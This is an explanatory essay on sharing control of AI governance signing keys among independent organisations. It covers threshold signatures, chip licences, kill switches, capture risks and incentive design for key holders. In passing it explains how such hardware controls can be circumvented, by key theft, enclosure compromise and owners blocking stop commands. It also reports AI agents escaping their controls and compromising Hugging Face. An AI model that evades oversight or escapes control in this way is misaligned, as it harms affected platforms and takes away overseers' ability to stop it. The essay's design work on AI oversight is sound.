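# Sharing control of AI governance signing keys among independent organisations and jurisdictions

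## What a governance signing key does and why control of it might be shared

A governance signing key is a secret cryptographic key used to sign safety-critical changes or permissions. A device or system accepts them only if they carry the key's signature. In AI, the key might be used to sign a new set of operating rules for a data-centre chip, a time-limited licence to keep running, or the release of a model. Whoever controls the key decides which changes go through. A single company or government could hold it, but engineers can also divide control among several organisations, so that the device accepts a change only after a set number of them have signed. Researchers have proposed sharing control in this way across national borders for the most powerful AI chips.

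A governance signing key uses the same mathematics as ordinary digital signatures. Most of the difficulty is in choosing which organisations will share control of it, and that choice depends on exactly what a signature proves.

### How a device checks a signature

A signature scheme gives each signer a private key to keep secret and a matching public key to share freely. The signer uses the private key to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature against that message. Deriving the private key from the public key would take an infeasible amount of computation.

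Firmware, the low-level software built into a device, can run to millions of bytes, so signers sign a short, fixed-length fingerprint of it called a hash. The widely used hash function SHA-256 reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, and changing one character of the file produces an unrelated hash.

A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows the procedure. Suppose the public key is the pair (3, 55), the private key is 27, and the hash of the message is 9. The signer raises 9 to the power 27 and divides by 55, and the remainder, 4, is the signature. The checker cubes 4 to get 64 and divides by 55, which leaves 9, matching the hash. If somebody alters the message so that its hash becomes 10, the check fails. A forger would need a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 55, and could find one by trial and error in a few minutes. Real RSA keys replace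 55 with a number of more than 600 digits, which makes trial and error impractical.

Chips verify signatures in the same way. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module*, part of the documentation for an open-source security chip, lists four steps: get the public key, compute the hash, perform the signature calculation, and check the result. According to documentation from the hardware maker Digi, a match establishes that the document has not changed and that the signature came from the private key paired with the public key used in the check. An attacker who can replace the device's public key can therefore sign anything and have the device accept it, so manufacturers usually fix the public key, or a hash of it, in the chip at the factory. The check does not assess the content of what was signed, so a reckless rule with a valid signature will pass.

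### One update, from draft to installation

In a hypothetical arrangement, five organisations each hold one key for the same fleet of AI chips: a developer that trains models, a chip maker, a cloud operator that runs the data centres, a public AI institute in another country, and an independent oversight organisation. The three companies share a home country. The oversight organisation is an oversight holder, meaning that its mission is to check AI developers and it earns nothing from shipping the product. Each chip runs under a ruleset, a body of machine-enforced rules that only a validly signed update can replace. Here, a valid update needs signatures from three of the five holders.

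Suppose the holders want a new rule under which any training run above a certain size must stop for a safety evaluation. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a design study for AI chips that enforce rules on their own use, includes pseudocode for the chip's side of the process. Filled out with the human side, it goes like this:

1. Engineers write the rule into new firmware and build a single file.
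2. Each holder examines the file and computes its hash on its own machines.
3. Each holder that approves signs the hash and returns the signature with its name attached.
4. Somebody bundles the file with the signatures and publishes it. Any channel will do, including a memory stick carried into a building with no internet connection, because a courier who tampers with the file only makes the signatures fail.
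5. The chip computes the hash for itself and works down the list of signatures. It skips any name missing from its stored list of authorised signers, skips a name it has already counted, and tests the rest against the stored public keys.
6. When the count reaches three, the check succeeds and the chip installs the update. If the list runs out first, the old ruleset stays.

Skipping repeated names prevents one holder from supplying all three signatures. The list of authorised signers deserves more attention. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that an update can change that list or the number of signatures that later updates need. Unless the design forbids it, three holders who can pass an ordinary rule can also remove the other two.

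Signatures on old rulesets stay valid indefinitely, so the chip has to store a minimum version number and reject any ruleset below it. An owner might also decline to install an update, which is why most designs give updates or licences an expiry date.

### Controlling groups, blocking groups and capture

A threshold, written *k* of *n*, is a rule that at least *k* of the *n* holders must sign for an action to be valid. Any set of holders large enough to authorise an action is a controlling group, and under a plain threshold that takes *k* of them. A blocking group is any set large enough to prevent an action. If *b* holders refuse, *n* − *b* remain, and the action fails once *n* − *b* is smaller than *k*. The smallest blocking group therefore has *n* − *k* + 1 members. For five holders:

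| Signatures required | Smallest controlling group | Smallest blocking group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Each row adds up to six, or *n* + 1 in general, so no threshold makes both bad approvals and obstruction hard. Changing the threshold to protect more against one reduces protection against the other by the same amount.

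Capture occurs when one party can control enough key holders to get the signatures it wants, whether through ownership, money, pressure, law or theft. A signature threshold doesn't account for who controls the holders, so if one investor controls three of the five, a three-of-five rule gives that investor the same power as a sole key. A party that can control only enough holders to block a decision cannot write new rules, but it can keep the existing ones from being changed, which may be all it wants if they suit it.

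### What a sole holder could do

With one holder, capturing the key means capturing one organisation.

Commercial pressure is probably the most likely reason for a sole keyholder to loosen the rules. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how governments might regulate AI through the chips it runs on, Sastry and colleagues (2024) doubt that cloud companies should decide for themselves which customers get large amounts of computing power, because they have "a profit incentive to overgrant access". A developer or chip maker with sole control of a ruleset would face the same pressure. If a rival shipped first or a large customer asked for an exception, it could loosen the rule immediately.

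The key can also be used to harm a particular state. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to the design study, considers a ruleset that throttles one type of AI chip or model because a particular state relies on it. The motive could be a political quarrel or a wish to force a leading country to share its technology. The companion study raises this as a danger of collusion among voting states, but a sole holder of the key could do it alone.

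Sharing control can also make coercion less likely. A sole holder has one set of executives and, usually, one government that can order them to sign. A holder whose signature is one of three can truthfully tell anyone threatening it that its signature alone would achieve nothing, so there is less reason to threaten it.

Theft may be the hardest of these to notice, because a thief with a copy of the private key can produce signatures indistinguishable from the real holder's. The thief could also wait months before using the key. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, it is trivial to show that an organisation signed an update, but showing that it did not sign one would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the key. Sastry and colleagues write that malicious people, or a misaligned AI system acting on its own, might use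 a remote disabling mechanism to attack computing infrastructure, causing large financial losses and in some cases endangering lives.

These arguments are based on what the mechanism's design would allow someone to do, not on recorded abuses of AI governance keys. They therefore show that the dangers are possible but provide little evidence of how often they would occur.

### Three kinds of separation

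Splitting a key helps only if the holders would not all fail for the same reason. Holders can be independent in at least three ways, each of which protects against a different threat.

Separate organisations have their own staff, buildings, computer systems and owners, so sharing control among them protects against theft, a corrupt employee or an order from a single organisation's board. If three of five holders must sign, a thief has to break into three organisations. The protection is weaker if all five store their keys in the same model of device and somebody finds a flaw in it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or pressure compromises or disables several holders at once.

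Spreading key holders across several countries protects against legal compulsion. Five unrelated companies in one country can all receive the same order at once. With holders in different countries, no single legislature, court or security service can compel enough of them to control the key, provided they have no parent companies, staff or servers in the country issuing the order.

Choosing key holders with separate incentives guards against pressure that involves neither theft nor a court order. Five competing AI developers in five countries would pass both of the earlier tests, but each might gain from a looser rule, and they could all approve it without conspiring. This is the case for giving a key to a body that earns nothing from the product's release.

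In the five-holder example, the developer, the chip maker and the cloud operator are separate organisations, but all three earn more when more chips do more work. If a change needs three of the five keys, they form a controlling group and can ignore the public institute and the oversight organisation, which hold 40 per cent of the keys but can block nothing. If it needs four, those two become a blocking group. The companies then need at least one of them for every change, so together the two can delay even an urgent repair.

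### From nuclear locks to AI chips

The idea appears in several texts on AI governance within a short period. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay arguing against building superintelligence, suggests in a footnote that chips could require signed messages from "N of M different governors". A governor here is a party that authorises a chip to operate.

Sastry and colleagues developed the idea further in February 2024. They imagined a "start switch" for risky training runs, with control shared among several parties or given to a third party. Chips would start processing a workload only after all parties had cryptographically signed it using multisignature protocols, which combine approvals from several keys. Within one country, the signers might be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body.

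They cited permissive action links as a precedent. These are the security systems that keep nuclear weapons locked until authorised people release them. They said the systems require several authorised people, which lowers the risk of error or malice and makes people more accountable for the decision. The analogy supports the proposal's technical claim that a dangerous machine can be kept inoperable until enough people consent. It gives much less support to the institutional part of the proposal, because officers who unlock a warhead serve in one chain of command and answer to one government, whereas the signers of an AI training run would include organisations that compete with or distrust one another.

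Sastry and colleagues call the proposal speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. Sharing control prevents any one actor from starting something with enormous consequences for everyone else, but it also gives great power to each party with a veto. Sastry and colleagues cite cases in which well-meant vetoes blocked the progress their creators wanted. Signers would also need to know enough about a training run to judge it, and some of that information would be commercially secret.

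A start switch requires signatures for every large run. The other main proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), requires them only when the rules change, and a device applies the rules in between. David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, originated the concept. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* described chips that check their own compliance with rules from a "multilateral decision-making process", with "multisignature contracts" as one way to renew the firmware. Its goal was to have convincing prototypes by the end of 2025.

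*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest general account. The British research funding agency ARIA commissioned the paper, and Dalrymple co-wrote it. In its design, a tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and a second, smaller computer called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor, which can certify facts about the work, such as that a training run stayed below a certain size, and can optionally block whatever breaks a ruleset. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and can also permanently disable the chip by burning out thousands of tiny fuses.

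Petrie and colleagues observe that rival powers would like a neutral inspector but cannot find one they all trust, so they propose a device to do the job. The device would not be neutral if one government set its rules, which is why shared signing matters to this design. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would hold control, from the chip's owner alone up to "a quorum of states".

In *flexHEG*, a talk on the design, Davidad set out three further requirements. The rules should be replaceable perhaps every ten minutes, fast enough to respond to an emergency. The design should include "a quorum to change the quorum", so that an arrangement between one or two countries could widen later without new hardware. Owners should also be able to trust that no authority has a secret way to shut them down. He divided the engineering into six problems and said that not all were completely solved.

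Physical security is the worst of these problems. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges that nation-state attackers can likely compromise the best enclosures now available, though it could not estimate the cost per chip. Anyone who can open an enclosure can get around a threshold rule stored inside it. Even with perfect enclosures, the rule would apply only to chips that have them, and Petrie and colleagues expect some computing power to stay outside any such scheme.

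### What exists in 2026

Both the start switch and flexHEG are still proposals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), a policy paper from April, recommends flexHEG-type mechanisms as part of a system that governments have yet to build. The closest recent product news concerns a related problem. In September, the company OPAQUE proposed the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that ties a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to approved hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the standard's public demonstration ran on synthetic evidence, not on real chips.

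Signing keys are common, and each usually has a single holder. On consumer devices, the manufacturer signs the firmware with its own private key, and the device accepts no other firmware. Publishers who sign model files do so to show users that the files are genuine, which gives outsiders no say in whether the model is released.

Server chips have begun to use more than a single key. OpenTitan distinguishes the "Silicon Creator", which makes the chip, from the "Silicon Owner", which runs it and signs its own boot software. When a chip changes hands, either the creator or the current owner has to endorse the new owner's keys, according to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*.

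Caliptra goes further and puts two signatures on the same firmware. It is an open-source security block that chip designers build into data-centre processors, and its specification comes from the CHIPS Alliance (2024), an industry group. AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia have contributed to it. Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server processors. Version 2.0, from July 2025, requires both the vendor and the owner to sign Caliptra's firmware, so that the vendor vouches for the code and the owner decides which updates its machines receive.

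At start-up, the chip hashes the vendor's public-key data and compares the result with a value burned into fuses during manufacturing. It does the same for the owner's keys if the owner has set the fuse for them. It then verifies both signatures, checks the firmware against the hashes they cover, and compares the firmware's version number with a counter in the fuses. The chip does not run firmware whose version number is too low, even if its signatures are valid.

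Caliptra follows a two-of-two rule only if the owner's fuse is set, because only then can either party block the firmware. If nobody has set the fuse, Caliptra takes the owner's public key from the firmware package, keeps it until the power goes off, and reports it to anyone who asks the chip to identify its software. An outside checker can then spot the wrong owner's key, but the chip will still start.

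The number of signatures can also overstate how widely control is shared. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification for the chip's permanent start-up code pairs a conventional signature with a quantum-resistant one for each party, in case the mathematics behind either is broken. Two holders therefore produce four signatures, and anyone who captures both holders can obtain all four.

Caliptra shows that large chip companies will accept a design in which the manufacturer cannot change firmware alone, but it is not evidence that they would accept an overseer. The vendor and owner are separate organisations, sometimes in separate countries, but both have a commercial interest in keeping the chips running, and they sign the security block's firmware, not permission to train or release a model. None of the systems described here is a working AI governance key shared with an oversight body, although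 a private arrangement could exist without publicity. Replacing a check for two named signers with a count of signatures from five would take little code, since the flexHEG pseudocode runs to about twenty lines, but getting a chip maker to include an outside body among the signers would take bargaining or law.

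## Deciding which actions need signatures

Once outside bodies hold shares of the key, somebody has to decide which actions need signatures. A device could require them for almost anything, but each requirement creates a risk that the holders will wrongly approve or wrongly refuse a request. Seven actions are the main candidates.

| Action | If the holders wrongly sign | If the holders wrongly refuse |
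|---|---|---|
| Loosening a ruleset | Every chip in the fleet permits something dangerous | Useful work waits, and customers may move to chips without the rule |
| Tightening a ruleset | Legitimate users lose computing power, perhaps in one country more than others | The chips go on permitting a newly discovered danger |
| Fixing a bug | A hidden weakness reaches every chip at once | A known weakness stays open |
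| Renewing an operating licence | A chip in the wrong hands keeps running | A lawful owner's chips stop |
| Approving a training run | A developer builds a model that it cannot control | Expensive chips stand idle and research waits |
| Releasing a model | Copies spread that nobody can recall | People go without a useful tool |
| Halting a system | People who depend on the system lose it | The harm continues |

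Wrongly withholding a signature and wrongly granting one differ most in whether anyone can undo the mistake. A developer whose training run is wrongly delayed by a month can start it the next month. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people have copies, and the signers cannot get them back by voting again.

Everyday computing should not require signatures. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue for aiming these mechanisms at the few frontier developers, who typically train on very large clusters, for instance ones with more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023.

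### Many signatures to permit, few to stop

Suppose wrongly approving a request would do harm *H*, wrongly refusing it would do harm *D*, and the key holders think the request is safe with probability *p*. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*H* from signing and *pD* from refusing, so signing is better only if *p* is greater than *H*/(*H* + *D*). If a wrongful approval would be 99 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal, the holders should be more than 99 per cent sure that the request is safe before they sign. If a wrongful refusal would be 99 times as harmful, anything over 1 per cent is enough.

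Requiring more signatures is a crude way to require more certainty, because a dangerous request then has to get past more reviewers, but it works only if they review separately. The main design rule is therefore to require many signatures for the choice that would be worse if mistaken, whether that is to allow an activity or to stop it, and few for the other. Nobody has measured *H* or *D* for AI, so the formula can rank the actions but cannot determine whether one of them needs three signatures or four.

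By this reasoning, tightening a ruleset should usually take fewer signatures than loosening it. The basic scheme in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* instead requires every approving state to sign any change. The paper acknowledges that the most risk-tolerant state then dominates, since it can veto each new restriction. Letting a smaller group tighten the rules removes that veto, but the group could tighten them to put pressure on a rival.

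*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that replacing the whole system might require a supermajority, while a smaller majority could change a setting within a preset range. For example, the smaller majority could halve the largest permitted training run but not cut it to zero.

This split also suits what a chip can check. A chip can detect that a limit has been lowered by comparing two numbers, but it cannot determine whether new firmware contains stricter rules, so it cannot distinguish a bug fix from a loosened rule labelled as one. Petrie and colleagues considered having chips restrict the content of future updates, but they think this is most likely infeasible in early versions because it would require a formal language precise enough to define a "backdoor" and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could update. Bug fixes therefore need as many signatures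 as loosening does, even though the delay leaves a known vulnerability unpatched. A smaller group can lower the limits while the fix awaits signatures.

All of this assumes that dangerous AI is a bigger worry than dangerous key holders. Someone more worried about the key holders might prefer a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also describes this option. One way to create a ratchet is to let owners decline updates, since they will then install only those that give them more freedom. Later key holders could not impose an abusive rule on owners, but nobody could make owners patch a security flaw or accept a new restriction when evidence of danger appears.

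### A model in training and a model in a hospital

Few people outside the developer depend on an unreleased model. Stopping its training by mistake wastes time and money, while continuing by mistake could let a dangerous system escape. Continuing training should therefore require many signatures, and stopping it should require few.

OpenAI already stops its own research models by default in some circumstances. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system goes down. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the company's responders must pause suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI overhauled its procedures after AI agents escaped their controls and compromised Hugging Face, an AI platform. It says its current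 monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before that breach.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. But OpenAI makes these decisions itself. Its promise to halt development at a critical level of risk is voluntary, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

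Requiring an outside signature would reduce that discretion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the feasibility of 20 hardware mechanisms and puts shared cryptographic control of training runs in the lowest category, "speculative", with no prototype. Designers have not settled what happens when a signer does not respond, or how much delay signing would add.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), an explainer from CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, points to the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants in hazardous conditions. A refinery usually has a safe state to stop in, but a hospital may not have one if it loses the model its emergency department uses to sort patients by urgency.

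A hospital can switch off a faulty model itself, without any signatures. A governance key adds only the power to stop the service against the hospital's wishes. Using that power should require many signatures, while keeping the service running should require few or none.

If the hospital rents space on shared chips, a chip-level stop triggered by another customer's behaviour could also take its service down by accident. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls a complete shutdown too drastic for many threats, partly because it disrupts other workloads on the same system, and favours slowing chips by degrees.

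Separating research chips from chips that serve users would help. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests letting states veto the operation of research chips, while chips that serve users run under a baseline ruleset. This is the restrictive set of rules a device falls back to when its current rules or licence expire. Petrie and colleagues add that authorities could sign a particular model, with its safeguards, as permanently allowed. The hospital's model would then keep running whatever happened to the licence. But people may discover a model's dangers long after its first use, and nobody could then withdraw the approval.

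### Why a licence is harder to evade than a stop command

Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely is to refuse to renew a time-limited licence. The chip's owner controls what reaches it and so can block a stop command, but cannot forge a renewal without the holders' private keys.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, shows how to build this into the chip itself. Manufacturers would scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across it, each controlling something essential, such as a circuit that adds numbers or routes data. Each block works like this:

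1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once, and the owner passes it to whoever authorises use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid for that nonce alone.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its wiring and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts the circuit it controls, and the chip no longer computes correctly.

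The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100. To unlock a stolen chip, a thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

Stealing the signing key would be much easier, because the key would satisfy every block at once. Petrie therefore recommends sharing control of the key and using different keys for different batches of chips. Narrow licences would limit the damage further. In *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for participatory governance of AI agents, each licence specifies a model, a computing budget and a time window, and the hardware enforces a maximum that no licence can exceed.

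The drawback of a licence scheme is that the chips stop whenever new signatures fail to arrive, even if nobody decided to stop them. A broken network link or a quarrel among the holders is enough. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would never run again. And because Petrie's allowance starts at zero, the hospital's chips would need new signatures to restart after a power cut.

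Longer licences reduce this risk but delay a deliberate stop. Petrie suggests making them last for days, so that people have time to restore communications or carry new licences in by hand. But with a seven-day licence, a chip renewed an hour before an alarm can run for almost another week. Control Room can carry out a stop in 35 seconds, because it runs inside a company that wants it to work. A shared key probably needs both a stop command for operators who will obey it and licences that expire for those who won't.

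Gomes notes that expiry can slow a chip down instead of stopping it completely. Ansari describes a design from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a valid licence drops to 1 per cent of its performance. A service that has to answer within seconds would still be unusable at that speed.

Another option is to require fewer signatures for extending the current ruleset than for replacing it. In the basic scheme from *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, every approver must sign a new ruleset, but a majority can extend the old one, so no single approver can force concessions by refusing to sign. A dispute then leaves the existing rules in force. If only one signature were needed for an extension, however, a holder could agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres, whose chips could not detect the newer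 version. Requiring few signatures for extensions is therefore safer for the hospital's chips than for a training cluster.

### Rules for everyone and powers over one actor

Licensing each chip separately makes it easier to single someone out than setting a ruleset, which normally applies to every chip alike. Petrie and colleagues accept that this power has uses, because an authority may know things that a chip cannot detect, such as an owner's failure to pass an audit. Suppose a government reports that it has lost a shipment of chips. Other governments may suspect that the chips are running in a secret data centre, and refusing to license those chips would reassure them.

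Key holders could use the same power to punish a critic, a competitor or a country on the wrong side of a trade dispute. This power is more tempting to abuse than a general rule because everyone else's chips keep working, so few other people have a reason to object. A general rule usually restricts the people who write it too. Key holders can still aim a general rule at one country, but they have to do so openly and in terms that may also restrict their allies.

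The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) objects that users in the US and abroad would fear a unilateral shutdown by the US government, and that American policymakers would be outraged if foreign governments tried the same thing. Ansari also considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because many states will not accept one party having so much leverage over them. Sharing the key among jurisdictions would directly address that objection, but Ansari finds that such arrangements exist only as concepts, with no detailed design.

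One safeguard is to accept a licence from any one of several states, so that a chip is disabled only if all of them refuse to license it. This reverses the rule for training runs, and it makes sense where the greater fear is that somebody will shut down a lawful owner. The drawback is that any one of those states can keep a dangerous operator running.

Anonymity can also help protect individual chips from being disabled. Some proposed chips would run only if the delay in a signal showed that they were near a trusted server. The server's owner could disable one by ignoring its signals, unless the chips sent them anonymously. Petrie and colleagues warn that even then, the owner could refuse to answer any chip that did not identify itself.

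### What a signature cannot reach

A governance key controls only the devices that check for its signature. Feldgoise and colleagues divide possible shutdowns into "intervention levels", from chips and physical infrastructure to software and communications. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical ability to act but may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Actions at any level can be narrow or broad. For example, an infrastructure operator can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre, and the broader action is likely to do more collateral damage.

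Different incidents call for different levels of intervention. If a criminal misuses a commercial model, blocking that person's network address or access to the model may be enough. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several intervention owners to act together. Axios describes a Salesforce product, Agent Kill Switch, that can halt a single request, session or agent by blocking the credentials it needs. The key in the five-holder example can stop the chips in its own fleet, but it controls none of these other measures and cannot stop an agent that has moved to another company's servers.

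Signatures also cannot control a model once it leaves governed hardware unencrypted, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it or train it further. Petrie and colleagues suggest a rule that prevents chips from sending large models to devices without the same controls. A release signature could lift that restriction for one model, but withdrawing the signature after the weights had left would have no effect. The chips can also fail to detect when a developer combines several models, each small enough to be allowed through, into one larger system.

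Some chips also never had the mechanism. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in all. Petrie's design is intended to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so it is not meant to stop someone who unlocks a handful.

*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that selling chips to many small buyers would make it much harder to regain control of them later. It suggests that governments limit those sales and promote remote access to large data centres instead. Until most high-end chips check for signatures, refusing to approve a training run will mainly affect developers who have no access to chips without this check.

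### A starting list for the five holders

The five holders could keep two groups of chips, one for training and one for services such as the hospital's. On expiry, training chips should fall back to the baseline ruleset, which permits small jobs but no large runs. For hospital chips, the baseline should allow the approved model to run. A service that runs by default can be halted only by a command, which its operator could block, but that risk is easier to accept with a hospital than with a training cluster.

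| Action | Default without signatures | Relative number of signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Loosen the ruleset | The current rules stay until they expire | Many |
| Tighten a limit within its preset range | The current limit stays until it expires | Few |
| Fix a bug in the firmware | The current firmware runs until it expires | Many |
| Approve a large training run | The run does not start | Many |
| Renew the licence for training chips | The chips fall back to the baseline ruleset | Many |
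| Halt a training run | The run continues until its licence expires | Few |
| Release a model's weights | The weights stay encrypted on governed chips | The most |
| Renew the licence for hospital chips | The approved model keeps running and other large jobs stop | Few |
| Halt the hospital service | The service continues | Many |

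## Choosing organisations with different incentives

Requiring many signatures stops a bad decision only if enough of the signers are willing to refuse. The three companies in the five-holder example are separate organisations but profit from the same decisions, so anyone choosing holders has to consider what each would gain or lose by signing, as well as who owns it.

### Why separate companies may sign alike

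The developer in the example earns money by releasing models, the cloud operator rents out the machines that train and run them, and the chip maker sells the processors in those machines. A rule that halved the largest permitted training run would probably reduce all three companies' incomes. The companies may also share customers and large investors, so a key holder that refuses a partner's request could lose business elsewhere.

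Personal investments can connect companies that look separate, so a designer who checked only for common parent companies would miss these links. In May 2026, Seetharaman reported for Reuters on the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and wrote that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had billions of dollars of investments in companies that worked with OpenAI. Altman said he generally recused himself where there might be a conflict.

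Most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the industry. Under the signing rule from the previous section, the public is better off with a signature only when *p*, the chance that the request is safe, is greater than *H*/(*H* + *D*), where *H* is the harm from a wrongful approval and *D* the harm from a wrongful refusal. But a key holder that bears only a fraction *s* of the first harm and a fraction *t* of the second benefits from signing whenever *p* is greater than *sH*/(*sH* + *tD*).

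In the earlier example, where *H* is 99 times *D*, the public would want 99 per cent confidence that a request is safe before anyone signs it. A company that bears 1 per cent of the harm from a bad release but half the loss from a delay would sign at about 66 per cent. If three such companies each think a request is 80 per cent likely to be safe, all three will sign when the public would want them all to refuse, so the second and third signatures add almost no protection.

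These fractions are invented, and real companies also fear lawsuits, new regulation and damage to their reputations, all of which increase *s*. Competitors' interests can also diverge, since a rival developer might be glad to delay another's release. But a rival may refuse a safe model as readily as a dangerous one, and two developers that need each other's signatures can trade approvals. They also have no reason to disagree about a general rule that would cost them both money.

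### The case for an oversight holder

An oversight body that holds a signing key has no sales to lose, so its director can wait for another test result without hurting the budget. By contrast, an executive who delays a profitable model for a month has to explain the missing revenue to investors.

An oversight holder is also easier than a developer to judge on the quality of its checking. Investors judge a developer mainly on its products, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it approved a release because the evidence was good or because it needed the money. If an organisation's only job is checking, others can compare its decisions with later events or with a second team's examination of the same request.

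An oversight holder's decisions should therefore be more informative than a company's. Suppose one request in ten is dangerous. If a company signs 90 per cent of dangerous requests and 99 per cent of safe ones, its signature lowers the chance that a request is dangerous only from 10 per cent to about 9 per cent. If an oversight holder refuses 80 per cent of dangerous requests and 5 per cent of safe ones, its signature lowers the chance to about 2 per cent and its refusal raises it to 64 per cent. Such a refusal gives the other holders, governments and the press good reason to re-examine the request.

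Taking away the profit motive removes one distortion, but a holder still needs some reason to care about useful work that never happens. In the same formula, a holder with some stake in preventing harm and none in avoiding delay has a *t* of zero, so it must be 100 per cent confident that a request is safe before signing. No real request will meet that standard. And if the oversight holder in the example refused half of the safe requests instead of 5 per cent, a refusal would raise the chance that a request was dangerous to only 15 per cent, and people would learn to ignore refusals. The ideal holder weighs harm and delay in the same proportion as the public does, so that *s* equals *t*.

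All of this assumes that checkers respond to who chooses and pays them. A large experiment on industrial pollution tested a similar assumption.

### How Gujarat changed its auditors' incentives

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the audit firm, which takes pollution readings and sends its report to the factory and the state regulator. A firm can audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator has to recertify each audit team every two years and can bar a firm that files false reports.

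Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- **Assignment.** The researchers gave each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not choose another.
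- **Payment.** A central pool paid each auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

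Late in the second year, the researchers added back-checks at factories under the old rules. These showed that auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent of the back-checks were over it. Many auditors had probably never taken the measurements. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the sample.

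Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Some false reporting continued, with auditors recording 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, where the back-checks found only 14 per cent.

The most useful result for choosing key holders concerns audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets of rules and still found the improvement. The same firms, with the same expertise, reported differently when the factory no longer chose and paid them, so the new system had not simply attracted more honest firms.

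The paper also cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. That study was not an experiment, but it supports the same conclusion.

These findings give good reason to expect that an AI overseer chosen and paid by a developer will become lenient. They do not show that independent funding alone would prevent this, because the researchers tested all their changes together. They argue that the changes depend on one another: without back-checks, a factory could bribe a well-paid auditor; without random assignment, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency; and if the fee were too low, nobody would do the work.

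Model safety is also harder to check than chimney emissions. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later and compare the two readings, but no agreed instrument measures whether a model is safe to release. A second team could back-check a signing decision by reviewing the same evidence and seeing whether it reaches the same conclusion. That would catch laziness and bribery, but not a mistake that both teams made.

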